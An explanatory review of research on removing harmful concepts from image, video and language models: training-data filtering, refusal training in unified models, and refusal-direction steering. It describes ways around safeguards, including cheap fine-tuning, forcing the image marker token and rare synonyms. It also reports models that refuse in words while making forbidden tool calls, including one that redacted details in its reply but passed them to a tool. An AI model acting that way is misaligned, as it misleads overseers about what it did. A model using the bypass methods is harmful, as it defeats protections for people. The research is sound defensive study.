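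Experiments also indicate how many concepts each method can remove at once before removal becomes less effective or the model's output suffers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, UCE remained stable with 20 concepts removed and ESD with five. On CogVideoX-5B, the refusal-vector method remained stable with five and VideoEraser with three. These limits come from different models and methods, so they don't show that removal is harder in video.

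For video, evaluation will probably need to change more than the removal methods. An image classifier can check each frame for a church, but averaging its scores over the whole clip could hide a church that appears in only a few frames. Actions are harder to evaluate because a single frame of a raised hand doesn't show whether the person is waving or about to hit someone. Lu and colleagues left actions out of their image tests.

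## Filtering the training data instead

Removing a concept from a trained model often leaves enough behind for someone to restore it. Developers can instead filter related material out of the training data. Two studies from 2025 tested this, one on language models and one on image generators. The language models still had little knowledge of the filtered subject after long retraining, but the image models could still generate what the filter was meant to prevent.

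### Language models that never read about dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to learn ordinary biology but not dual-use knowledge, which can serve both legitimate research and weapons-making. They trained a baseline model on all the text and the others on filtered versions.

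The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of technical terms. It flagged 8.42% of documents in the main training phase. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training set. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase of more specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

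They tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, which were also used to evaluate ELM. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format where the model does not see the options side by side. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no clear decline.

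The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only after training. One such protection, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid it but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

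This resistance is large compared with that of other methods but small in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for such an attack costs less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing. The WMDP datasets and questions, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

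Filtering does not help when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the baseline then answered well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant text in the prompt. A filtered model with a web search tool could therefore look up much of what it never learned.

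### Image models trained without children

Child-protection organisations recommend removing pictures of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content. Removing only abuse images isn't enough, because a model that has learned about both subjects separately may be able to combine them. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this recommendation in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Using real abuse material would have been illegal and unethical, so they chose a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The filter removes pictures of children and leaves pictures of glasses.

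Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children. The most accurate found 93.9% of the child images in a labelled sample, but it also flagged 35% of the images without children. The best detector using only captions found just 59% of the child images. They used the most accurate detector to filter datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, which removed about 27% of each. They estimate that at least 9,800 child images remained in the smaller dataset and about 519,000 in the larger one, where the detector found only 87.3% of the child images.

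They then trained image generators with the design of the first Stable Diffusion, with and without the filter, and asked people to judge the pictures. To measure difficulty, they calculated how many attempts a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, this is the smallest n for which:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, or a success rate of about 23% per picture, which was only a few more attempts than the unfiltered models needed. Filtering also made the judges less confident that the pictures showed a child, and the people in them looked several years older.

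Fine-tuning on 1,000 images of children removed most of the remaining protection. The filtered model trained on the smaller dataset then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the filtered model trained on the larger dataset needed no extra attempts.

Better detectors would not solve this problem. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose Sprigatito, a cat from the Pokémon games that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 outputs showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

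The child filter also changed legitimate pictures. With the larger dataset, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had contained children. Both filtered models drew mothers as older, and the one trained on the larger dataset more often drew women as paintings or other stylised images. A standard measure of image quality mostly did not reflect these changes. A detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of the problems but introduced others.

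Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abuse imagery is more complex than their stand-in, so the number of attempts may not apply to it. Their models were also small by commercial standards. The researchers expect filtering to be less effective on larger training sets, because the same detector would miss more images.

### Different bars for success

The two studies define success differently. O'Brien and colleagues measure average accuracy over many questions, so a model that answers a quarter of four-option questions correctly, no better than guessing, counts as lacking the filtered knowledge. Creţu and colleagues consider filtering to have failed if an image model still produces the unwanted content about a quarter of the time, because a user can try again.

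The stricter bar makes sense for images because anyone can generate several pictures, see which ones show what they asked for, and discard the rest. Repeated attempts help much less with text, since a person who lacks technical knowledge usually can't tell which of several conflicting answers is correct. So part of the apparent gap between text and images comes from how people use the outputs, and would remain even if both filters worked equally well.

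The choice of measure also matters among studies of language models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data of a language model with about 1 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. This took about 100,000 tokens, roughly one three-thousandth of the amount in O'Brien's longest attack. The two studies differ in subject and model size, but *DETER*'s test is probably also easier to pass. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning many of the facts that an exam would test.

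Glarou and Jaggi also made filtering harder to undo. At regular intervals during training, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Undoing the filtering then took 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The model's predictions on other text were almost as good as before.

### How many examples a model needs

Filtering may work worse for images because a generator can learn a visual concept from very few examples. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested this for fine-tuning in *Opt-In Art*. They trained an image model on about 9 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art, then fine-tuned it on between 9 and 50 paintings by a single artist. In 76% of comparisons, people judged its pictures closer to the artist's style than those from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on millions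 of artworks and received the artist's name in the prompt. After filtering, about 0.7% of the photographs still contained some art, such as a sculpture or a logo.

A model needs more examples to pick up a concept from a mixed web dataset. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimate that Stable Diffusion starts to imitate a person's face or an art style after about 200 to 600 training images. They compared hundreds of people and styles that already appeared in the data with different frequencies, rather than retraining the model with different numbers of images. To do this, they assumed that the people and styles were all about equally easy to learn.

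This estimate shows why a developer can't predict whether a filter will work from its detector's accuracy alone. A filter that catches 94% of an actor's pictures leaves 600 in a dataset that had 10,000, which may be enough for imitation, but only 60 in one that had 1,000, which is probably too few. "Child" is a much broader concept than one face, but both of Creţu's filtered datasets still contained thousands of examples.

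The matching explanation for text is that technical knowledge consists of many separate facts spread over many documents. A paper that the filter misses would then teach the model only a few facts, whereas a stray photograph of a child helps an image generator learn what children in general look like. This explanation is plausible but untested. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents, which a filter can remove. The two ideas are compatible, because a small share of a huge dataset can still hold many separate facts.

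Other evidence suggests that a wide spread can also make filtering harder. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens within documents. When they removed documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed tokens, it did only as well as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. The document-filtered model must therefore have learned much of its medical knowledge from short passages in documents that the filter kept.

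A fair comparison would leave the same small amount of forbidden material in a text dataset and an image dataset, then measure what each model learned. These studies instead vary the amount within one modality, or compare models that differ in many other ways.

### Composing a concept from familiar parts

A filter can also fail when a model combines things it learned separately. An image generator trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse, even if no training picture shows both. To prevent a forbidden combination, the developer has to remove all pictures of at least one of its parts, including many harmless ones. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model, GLIDE, whose developers removed all pictures of people from the training data. They could not get it to draw people, but few users would want a generator with that limitation.

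In the Sprigatito experiment, the original model had seen cats, cartoons and glasses, but it could not produce Sprigatito from them. After fine-tuning taught it the character, it could add glasses to it. Composition seems to work well for joining two known concepts and less well for producing a specific concept that was missing from the training data.

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled evidence on images so far. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter flow model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 90% designed to elicit unsafe pictures, and used a classifier to judge the results.

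| Training images | Share flagged as unsafe | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 million, synthetic | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 7.9 million, synthetic | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 7.9 million, synthetic | 0% | 16.6% |
| 6.7 million, synthetic, passed by four classifiers | 0% | 13.6% |
| 1.5 million, real | 0% | 23.1% |

Filtering clearly reduced unsafe outputs without noticeably lowering image quality. But even with the strictest filter, the model produced more than half as many unsafe outputs as the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data.

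Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the models probably compose unsafe pictures from individually safe parts. They ruled out other explanations but did not test composition directly. One other explanation is that the filter missed some unsafe images. A majority of the other three classifiers flagged about 1% of the images that the first had passed, which Friedrich and colleagues consider far too few to matter. This is less certain given their own results, in which training data with only 1.2% unsafe images had raised the share of unsafe outputs by four percentage points. The model trained on images that all four classifiers passed is stronger evidence, because 13.6% of its outputs were still unsafe.

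The network that encodes the prompt also contributes to unsafe outputs. With no unsafe images in the training data, replacing this network with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to avoid unsafe content, lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 9.6%. Composition in the image generator therefore explains at most part of the unsafe output.

Nudity and sexual content became much rarer in the output as filtering reduced their share of the training data, but hateful imagery and self-harm showed no clear trend. Hateful pictures often depend on how ordinary people and objects appear together, so they are easier to compose from safe parts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering text also works better for some subjects than others. They cite other studies in which filtering out toxic writing did not reliably make language models safer. They suggest, but have not tested, that filtering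 is better at removing precise knowledge than general tendencies such as rudeness.

Harmless fine-tuning also affected the image and language models differently. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained without flagged images on a small set of attractive, safe pictures, its unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the model became better at drawing realistic scenes, including unsafe ones. O'Brien's filtered language models gained no dual-use knowledge from fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which could have restored that knowledge only if they contained the missing facts.

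### Model size and method of generation

Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger language models back more than smaller ones. When Friedrich and colleagues tripled their image model to 3.6 billion parameters, its share of unsafe outputs barely changed, from 16.6% to 16.3%. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign yet that filtering has more effect on larger image models.

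Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on a third kind of data, proteins. Protein language models treat a protein as a string of letters and learn to predict hidden letters. When the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, the models became worse at predicting them but stayed about as good at predicting others. The gap widened as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing only some virus families mostly hurt performance on those families, so the models could not easily make up for the missing proteins with what they had learned from related ones. This resembles the text results more than the image results. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins still restored the lost performance for under $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

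The protein models fill in hidden positions rather than generating from left to right, so selective filtering doesn't depend on token-by-token generation. The image experiments all used diffusion or flow models, so their weaker results could come from either images or denoising. Training a token-based image generator such as Janus-Pro on filtered images would help separate the two.

### Evidence from video

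For video, the available evidence comes from how people use released models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) first compares three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2 but not for version 1. On a large model-sharing site, the researchers found 37,075 modified copies of version 1 tagged as sexual, 186 of version 2, and 19,015 of SDXL, whose developers did not report such a filter.

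These counts overstate the effect of filtering, because version 2 was unpopular overall. Version 1 had 49 sexual modified copies for every 100 others, and version 2 had 20, a much smaller drop than in the raw counts. Some people may also have avoided version 2 because of the filter and used version 1 instead. A filter that fine-tuning can undo may still reduce misuse if it makes a model inconvenient, but the benefit shrinks when a similar unfiltered model is freely available.

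A developer's report that it filtered its training data doesn't guarantee that people can't use the model to make sexual videos. Alibaba says it scored all the training data for its video model Wan 2.1 for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material, but Kamachee and colleagues found that people use the Wan 2 models disproportionately for sexual videos. Alibaba gives no details of the filter and did not reply to their questions, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed too many clips, whether the model composes such scenes from other footage, or whether users restored the ability through fine-tuning. Of the developers of ten popular open video models, only Alibaba and the makers of CogVideoX reported filtering sexual content, and neither explained how.

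## Training refusals in a model that both writes and draws

Filters on training data miss some material, so developers also train models to refuse requests. A unified model such as Janus-Pro can learn to do this, unlike Stable Diffusion. Janus-Pro begins each image with a special marker token, so when a user asks for a picture, it can either produce that token and start drawing or write a refusal. Developers can therefore teach refusals entirely in text, and researchers can then test whether they extend to requests for images.

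### Posters that ChatGPT-5 could draw but not describe

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) first studied how well a unified model can describe in words what it can draw. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory, without web search or access to the originals, and to describe the same posters in separate conversations. They named the result after aphasia, a loss of language in people. A model with modal aphasia can draw something accurately but can't say what it looks like.

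Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, compared each drawing and description with the real poster and turned the details into one checklist per film. The researchers corrected the checklists by hand. For the second Harry Potter film, one item required Harry to hold the Sword of Gryffindor, and another required Draco Malfoy to be absent. About 6% of the items were wrong in the drawings, and 45% were wrong in the descriptions. ChatGPT-5's description of the Harry Potter poster gave Harry a wand and added Dumbledore, Snape, Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which appear on the real poster.

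The checklist put the descriptions at a slight disadvantage because its "should be absent" items came from invented details the grader had already noticed, nearly all of them in the text. In the one grading run with full public counts, leaving these items out lowers the descriptions' error rate from 44% to 35%, which is still about seven times the drawings' 5% on the remaining items. The drawings also benefited because the researchers kept the best picture when ChatGPT-5 offered several and did not count small differences in faces as errors.

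ChatGPT-5 was the only model Aerni and colleagues tried that could reproduce the posters. OpenAI has not published its architecture, and the chat model may pass image requests to a second network. If it does, a gap between what ChatGPT-5 can draw and what it can describe would be much less surprising. Aerni and colleagues argue that the two must at least share an internal representation, since ChatGPT-5 can edit a picture accurately over several messages, but they acknowledge that the details are unknown.

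### Invented names for faces and shapes

To study the gap in models whose design is public, Aerni and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro and the 1.5-billion-parameter Harmon on things that neither had seen before. Unlike Janus-Pro, Harmon generates an image by filling in masked parts over several rounds. The researchers updated only the language backbone, which also writes text, so whatever the models learned had to be stored there.

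The first dataset had 600 synthetic portraits, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. Each portrait had an invented name such as "Halsey Welson". After training, the models drew the right features when given a name. The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about the same people, such as what colour their eyes were. Accuracy was about a third of what it had been for the drawings, barely above the 20% or so expected from guessing.

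A model could pass the drawing test by memorising 600 pictures, so the second dataset tested whether the models had learned separate concepts. It had 840 simple images that combined six colours, five background patterns, four positions and seven shapes, and each of these features had a made-up name. The models trained on 80% of the combinations and then drew the remaining 20% accurately, so they had learned how to draw what each word stood for, but they still could not translate the words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of images, but when asked which position a word stood for, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. For shapes, it chose the right answer about 23% of the time, against 14% for guessing.

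Multiple-choice questions should have helped the text side, since they list the possible answers and allow guessing. The researchers also discarded replies they could not interpret instead of counting them as wrong. Harmon writes poorly in general, which could explain some of its errors. But when the question described a face, Harmon answered well above chance, so it could use the information when given it.

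The training explains much of this result. The models were trained thousands of times on a name followed by a picture, but never on the name followed by a description. Aerni and colleagues compare this with the reversal curse, in which a language model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer questions about B. Web pages have a similar imbalance, because a film's title appears next to its poster more often than next to a careful description of the poster.

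Knowledge also seems to transfer poorly in the other direction. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, trained Janus-Pro on Welsh Wikipedia text. Its perplexity on new Welsh text improved from 40.7 to 9.6. They also had it draw from 30 Welsh prompts and measured how well the pictures matched the English versions. The training closed only 3% of the gap between Welsh and English prompts. This comes from a single training run, and the model may have learned the look of Welsh encyclopedia articles more than the meaning of the words. Still, as with faces and shapes, training one kind of output in a shared network did little for the other.

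### A refusal that missed a synonym

Aerni and colleagues next tested how this affects a safeguard. They imagined a company that wants its unified model never to draw feet, a harmless stand-in for forbidden material. The company does not know that some training images came with an obscure name for feet, as when online forums use code words for illegal subjects.

They built this situation in Janus-Pro in two stages. In the first, they used 50 photographs to teach the model to draw feet when a prompt contained "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten search results on Google. In the second, they trained it to respond with a one-sentence refusal to 110 prompts that asked for pictures of feet, some with deliberate misspellings, and with a short agreement followed by the marker that opens an image to 110 prompts about other things. They repeated the whole procedure three times with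 different random seeds.

| Request | Average share refused |
|---|---|
| Other subjects | 0% |
| Feet, by their ordinary name | 89% |
| Feet, by the rare phrase | 24% |

Two of the three models never refused the rare phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time to produce the average. Chance differences in training can apparently determine whether a refusal extends to a synonym. A company that doesn't know the synonym can't test whether its model refuses it.

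The researchers also forced the model to draw by inserting the image marker themselves. It then produced recognisable feet in response to both the ordinary name and the rare phrase, and refusal training had not reduced this ability. The safeguard therefore works by avoidance, as ESD does. Anyone who downloads the weights can insert the marker, although users of a website can't.

This experiment shows that the failure can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does. The researchers planted the association themselves, using only pictures. A real code word would probably also appear in written discussions, which could teach the model what the word means and so allow the refusal training to apply to it. They used one fairly small model and 220 training prompts, far fewer and less varied than a commercial developer would use. They also left out the other safeguards of a deployed service,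 such as a classifier that would check finished pictures for feet whatever word the prompt had used.

Modal aphasia is also only one possible explanation of the result. The model decides whether to refuse from a text prompt, before it draws anything, so the refusal training may not have generalized from one phrase to another. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could teach Janus-Pro through text alone that "secondary balance units" are feet, then repeat the refusal training. If the model refused the phrase after learning it from text but not after learning it from pictures, the gap between writing and drawing would explain the result. If it refused in neither case, the cause would be that the refusal training was too narrow.

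Aerni and colleagues warn more broadly about filters that check only captions. Suppose a developer deletes every training image whose caption mentions nudity. Nude images whose captions don't mention it stay in the dataset, and the model can learn to draw nudity in response to the words in those captions. Questioning the model in text may not reveal this, because it may be unable to describe in text what those words make it draw. Unlearning that works only on text could miss the ability for the same reason. Caption filters can miss many images, as Creţu and colleagues found when they used captions to detect images of children.

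### How released unified models respond

Most open unified models have no opportunity to refuse an image request. In Janus-Pro's standard image mode, the software automatically inserts the marker that opens an image, so the network's first output is already part of the image. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, sent 2,939 malicious requests of several kinds to language, vision-language and unified models. Janus-Pro explicitly refused 39.8% of the requests for harmful text and none of the requests for harmful images. None of the other open unified models whose image generation they tested refused any image requests either. They attribute this to the separate image pipeline, which makes refusal structurally difficult.

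Janus-Pro never refused, but the automatic judge rated only 19.7% of its pictures as unsafe in light of the request. Some of the others were probably harmless only because the model failed to draw what the prompt asked for.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for Janus-Pro, with harmful images in 64.1% of cases. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so neither number is a fixed property of the model. The UniSAFE benchmark also compares images with text. The table gives the share of test cases that led to harmful output for five of the models.

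| Model | Text request, image output | Text request, text output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 36.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 54.5% |
| Show-o | 60.6% | 15.5% |

Of the 12 models tested on both tasks, 11 were less safe when producing images than when producing text. However, the image and text tests used different scenarios and lists of forbidden subjects, so the image requests may have been harder to handle. The Gemini 2.5 figures also come from separate image and text models, so they can't show how a refusal spreads within a single network.

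GPT-5 wrote most of its text refusals itself, while the surrounding system blocked all of the refused image requests, probably with extra filters. The gap between GPT-5's text and image results may therefore reflect the difference between a trained refusal and a filter.

Teaching a language model to draw can also weaken the refusals it already had. Peng and colleagues compared unified models with the language models they were built from. Three of the unified models were built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training.

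| Model | Safe responses to malicious text requests |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | 66.0% |
| Bagel | 51.4% |

The loss of refusals was visible in the first token of the reply. On 630 unsafe text prompts, Qwen2.5 gave an average probability of 94% to tokens that begin a refusal. The average was 17% in Tar-7B and below 0.002% in Bagel. The three unified models differ in many ways besides their ability to draw, but the wide spread in their results suggests that the damage depends on how developers carry out the extra training.

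Peng and colleagues also list Janus-Pro as an example of lost safety, because it responded safely to 63.5% of these requests, while the related chatbot DeepSeek-VL-Chat responded safely to 97.8%. That comparison is weaker because Janus-Pro's developers started from a base model without a chatbot's safety training. The vision-language model built on the same base scored 64.8%, so Janus-Pro may never have had the refusals it appears to have lost.

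Colasurdo and colleagues show that later image training can erase what a model recently learned in text. They taught Janus-Pro Welsh, then trained the same weights to draw in an anime style. The model's perplexity on Welsh text rose from 9.56 to 4,634, far worse than before it had learned any Welsh. The image training did not limit changes to the model's text output. A refusal taught in text could be just as vulnerable, although they tested languages and medical writing, not refusals.

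### Refusing in words while acting

A similar gap occurs in models that produce no images. Many chatbots can make tool calls, which are structured messages that other software carries out, such as database queries. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in their reply also avoid making forbidden tool calls. They gave six leading models of the time simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, law and finance, and asked for records that the models should not open. They checked separately whether the final reply refused and whether the model had made a forbidden call.

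All six models sometimes refused in words even though they had made a forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 (about 5%) of the roughly 4,500 test conversations where the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised and to decline requests that seemed to break privacy rules. Other instructions encouraged the models to use their tools freely. Under these, GPT-5.2's final reply refused in 266 conversations, and in 211 of them (79.3%) it had made a forbidden call. That share was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranged from 34% to 53% for the other four models.

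These numbers probably overstate how often a model refuses a request while knowingly carrying it out. The tool calls come before the final reply, so a model may open a record, identify it as sensitive and then decline to reveal it. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the query has already gone through. That is reasonable for a medical database, but it is a different mistake from ignoring one's own refusal. GPT-5.2's behaviour is harder to excuse in some conversations, where it replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but passed the real details to a tool.

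Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training rewards refusals in text but only partly changes which tool calls a model makes. They present this as a hypothesis because they observed only the models' behaviour. Their results show that text refusals and tool calls are at least connected. Adding safety instructions raised the share of conversations without a forbidden tool call for every model, including from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2.

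A model's refusal in its written reply can fail to extend to its tool calls, even though the same network produces both as text tokens. It can also fail to extend to a different wording of the same message. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) reports this second failure in image generators and in a text-only test, where an open model refused 29.6% of harmful statements put directly but 19.4% of rewordings that it understood to mean the same.

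In each of these cases, the safety training covered some outputs or wordings and spread only partly to others, so the failure in the feet experiment doesn't need an explanation specific to images. Images do add two difficulties. The usual software skips the point at which the model could refuse, and a model can learn from pictures to draw something it can't name.

### Remedies proposed in 2026

One approach that requires few resources is to have the model plan a picture in words before drawing it. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) reports that this consistently reduced unsafe images, partly because the written plans described the scene in more neutral terms, but that the protection was fragile and deliberate attempts could bypass it. The results for the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 are consistent with this, although OpenAI had trained that mode's language model for the purpose. Planning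 in words may help least with the problem that Aerni and colleagues describe, because if a model can't describe what "secondary balance units" look like, its plan may not reveal that it is about to draw feet.

Aerni and colleagues suggest that models may need to draw as part of their reasoning, so that they can look at a picture instead of recalling it in words. They tried a simple version by telling ChatGPT-5 to visualise each poster before describing it. The descriptions still had far more errors than the drawings. This wasn't a real test of the idea, because ChatGPT-5 could not generate images while reasoning.

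*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) does use the model's ability to look at its own pictures. The method changes the vectors in the image codebook of models such as Janus-Pro. The model generates pictures from a set of prompts and then judges which ones are harmful. For each harmful picture, it rewrites the prompt with as few changes as possible and draws a safe counterpart. The difference between the two, averaged over n pairs, is:

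E = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Fᵢ,harmful − Fᵢ,safe)

Here F lists the codebook vectors of all the patches in a picture. Backgrounds and other harmless details should mostly cancel out in the average. A standard decomposition of E then finds the few directions in which harmful and safe pictures differ most. If the columns of V are these directions, P = VVᵀ picks out the part of any vector that lies along them, and the method removes that part from the codebook W:

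W_new = W(I − λP)

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and λ sets the strength of the removal. If the harmful direction is the first coordinate, a codebook vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) at λ = 1 and (1.5, 4) at λ = 0.5. The removal can spoil the pictures, so a second step fine-tunes the codebook on safe images, allowing only changes outside the harmful directions. The two steps repeat until safety stops improving.

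The paper reports that the method made five unified models safer and that several rounds worked better than one round with the same amount of data. Because the method changes what the model can draw in response to any prompt, a synonym the developer doesn't know should get round it less easily than it gets round refusal training. But codebook entries stand for small patches of an image, and harmless pictures use many of the same entries, so the edit could change those pictures too.

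The method also depends on the model's own judgement, because harmful pictures that the model misclassifies as safe would never enter the comparison. When Lee and colleagues asked unified models whether their outputs were unsafe, most of the leading models' answers matched those of outside judges only about 60% of the time. Another method from June 2026, *Obliviate*, removes concepts from image generators that work token by token.

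Colasurdo and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty on the model's text output could prevent the loss of text abilities during image training. The penalty protected the abilities that the original model had, and the model learned the new drawing style just as well. It did not preserve the model's Welsh, because the penalty was computed against the original model, which had not learned any. A developer who wants to protect newly trained refusals would therefore need to compute the penalty against a version of the model that already refuses.

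## Applying a refusal direction found in text to images

Unified models that learned to refuse in text often still drew what they should have refused. Developers can also try to transfer a safeguard from text to images through a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes. If harmful text and harmful images shift these numbers in the same direction, a developer can find that direction in text, where examples are easier to collect, and use it on images.

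### Finding the direction and adding it back

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a single refusal direction largely controls whether a language model declines a request, and that suppressing it makes the model comply. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, strengthened the direction instead, in models that read images as well as text. They gave each model 100 harmful and 100 ordinary text instructions and recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the reply begins. They kept the harmful instructions that the model refused and the ordinary ones that it answered, and subtracted one average from the other:

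d = mean activation on refused prompts − mean activation on answered prompts

Dividing d by its length gives d̂, a direction of length 1. When the model is in use, its activation h at the chosen layer becomes:

h_new = h + α × (h · d̂) × d̂

The product h · d̂ measures how far the activation already points towards refusal, and α sets the strength of the steering. If d̂ lies along the first coordinate and α is 1, the activation (2, 5) becomes (4, 5), which makes a refusal more likely, while (−2, 5) becomes (−4, 5), which makes an answer more likely.

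In these models, an encoder turns the image into vectors, which a language model processes in the same layers as the words of the prompt. D'Incà and colleagues steered Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B one layer at a time, at a strength of 1, while the models captioned safe and unsafe images. For most of the layers steered, the models refused more of the unsafe images than of the safe ones. Refusals of unsafe images peaked at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL, layer 19 in InternVL and layer 31 in Gemma. But steering Gemma at layer 10 made it refuse 96.4% of the safe images.

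Stronger steering made Qwen3-VL and InternVL refuse more images of both kinds. Gemma tolerated less steering, and its safety was already getting worse at a strength of 2.0. The models also lost accuracy on a general test as the strength increased.

### Subtracting what all pictures have in common

The models refused safe images because nearly every image, whatever it showed, pushed the activations towards refusal. Suppose answered text lies at −1 along the refusal direction and refused text at +1. If the presence of an image adds 4, a safe image lands at 3 and an unsafe one at 5, so both look like text that the model would refuse.

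D'Incà and colleagues estimated this shared component with 128 randomly coloured images, which show nothing safe or unsafe. They averaged the activations for these images and subtracted that average from each real image's activation. In the example, subtracting 4 leaves the safe image at −1 and the unsafe one at +1. Eight coloured images worked almost as well as 128.

The full method, MARS, steers an activation only if it still points towards refusal after this centring. It selects the layer using text data and the coloured images, and sets the step size from the distance to the nearer of the two text averages. The table shows how often five models refused to caption images. Before steering, no model refused more than 0.5% of the safe images.

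| Model | Unsafe images refused, original | Unsafe images refused, MARS | Safe images refused, MARS | Safe images refused, MARS without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Molmo2 | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% | 99.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

Four of the models kept their accuracy on a test of visual reasoning, but Qwen3.5's fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. The method also worked on video, though unevenly. For harmful videos paired with innocent-sounding questions, it raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL's only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

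These rates count replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a bland, harmless caption for a violent picture counts as a failure, even though a content moderator might need one. In a harder test with harmful instructions embedded in images, the researchers also used a safety classifier, which rated 82.1% of Gemma's replies as safe with MARS and 37.4% without it, so the steering did more than add apologies.

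### Harm split between a picture and a question

Some requests are harmful only when the picture and the text are read together. For example, a user might ask how to swap the parts of "this mechanical item" and attach a photo of a gun. In a pilot test reported in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that 98.3% of replies were safe when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% were safe when the harm was in the image.

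In 37% of the 200 Qwen3-VL failures reviewed, the reply ignored the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, it addressed that part but raised no concern about it. In the gun example, the model correctly identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its components.

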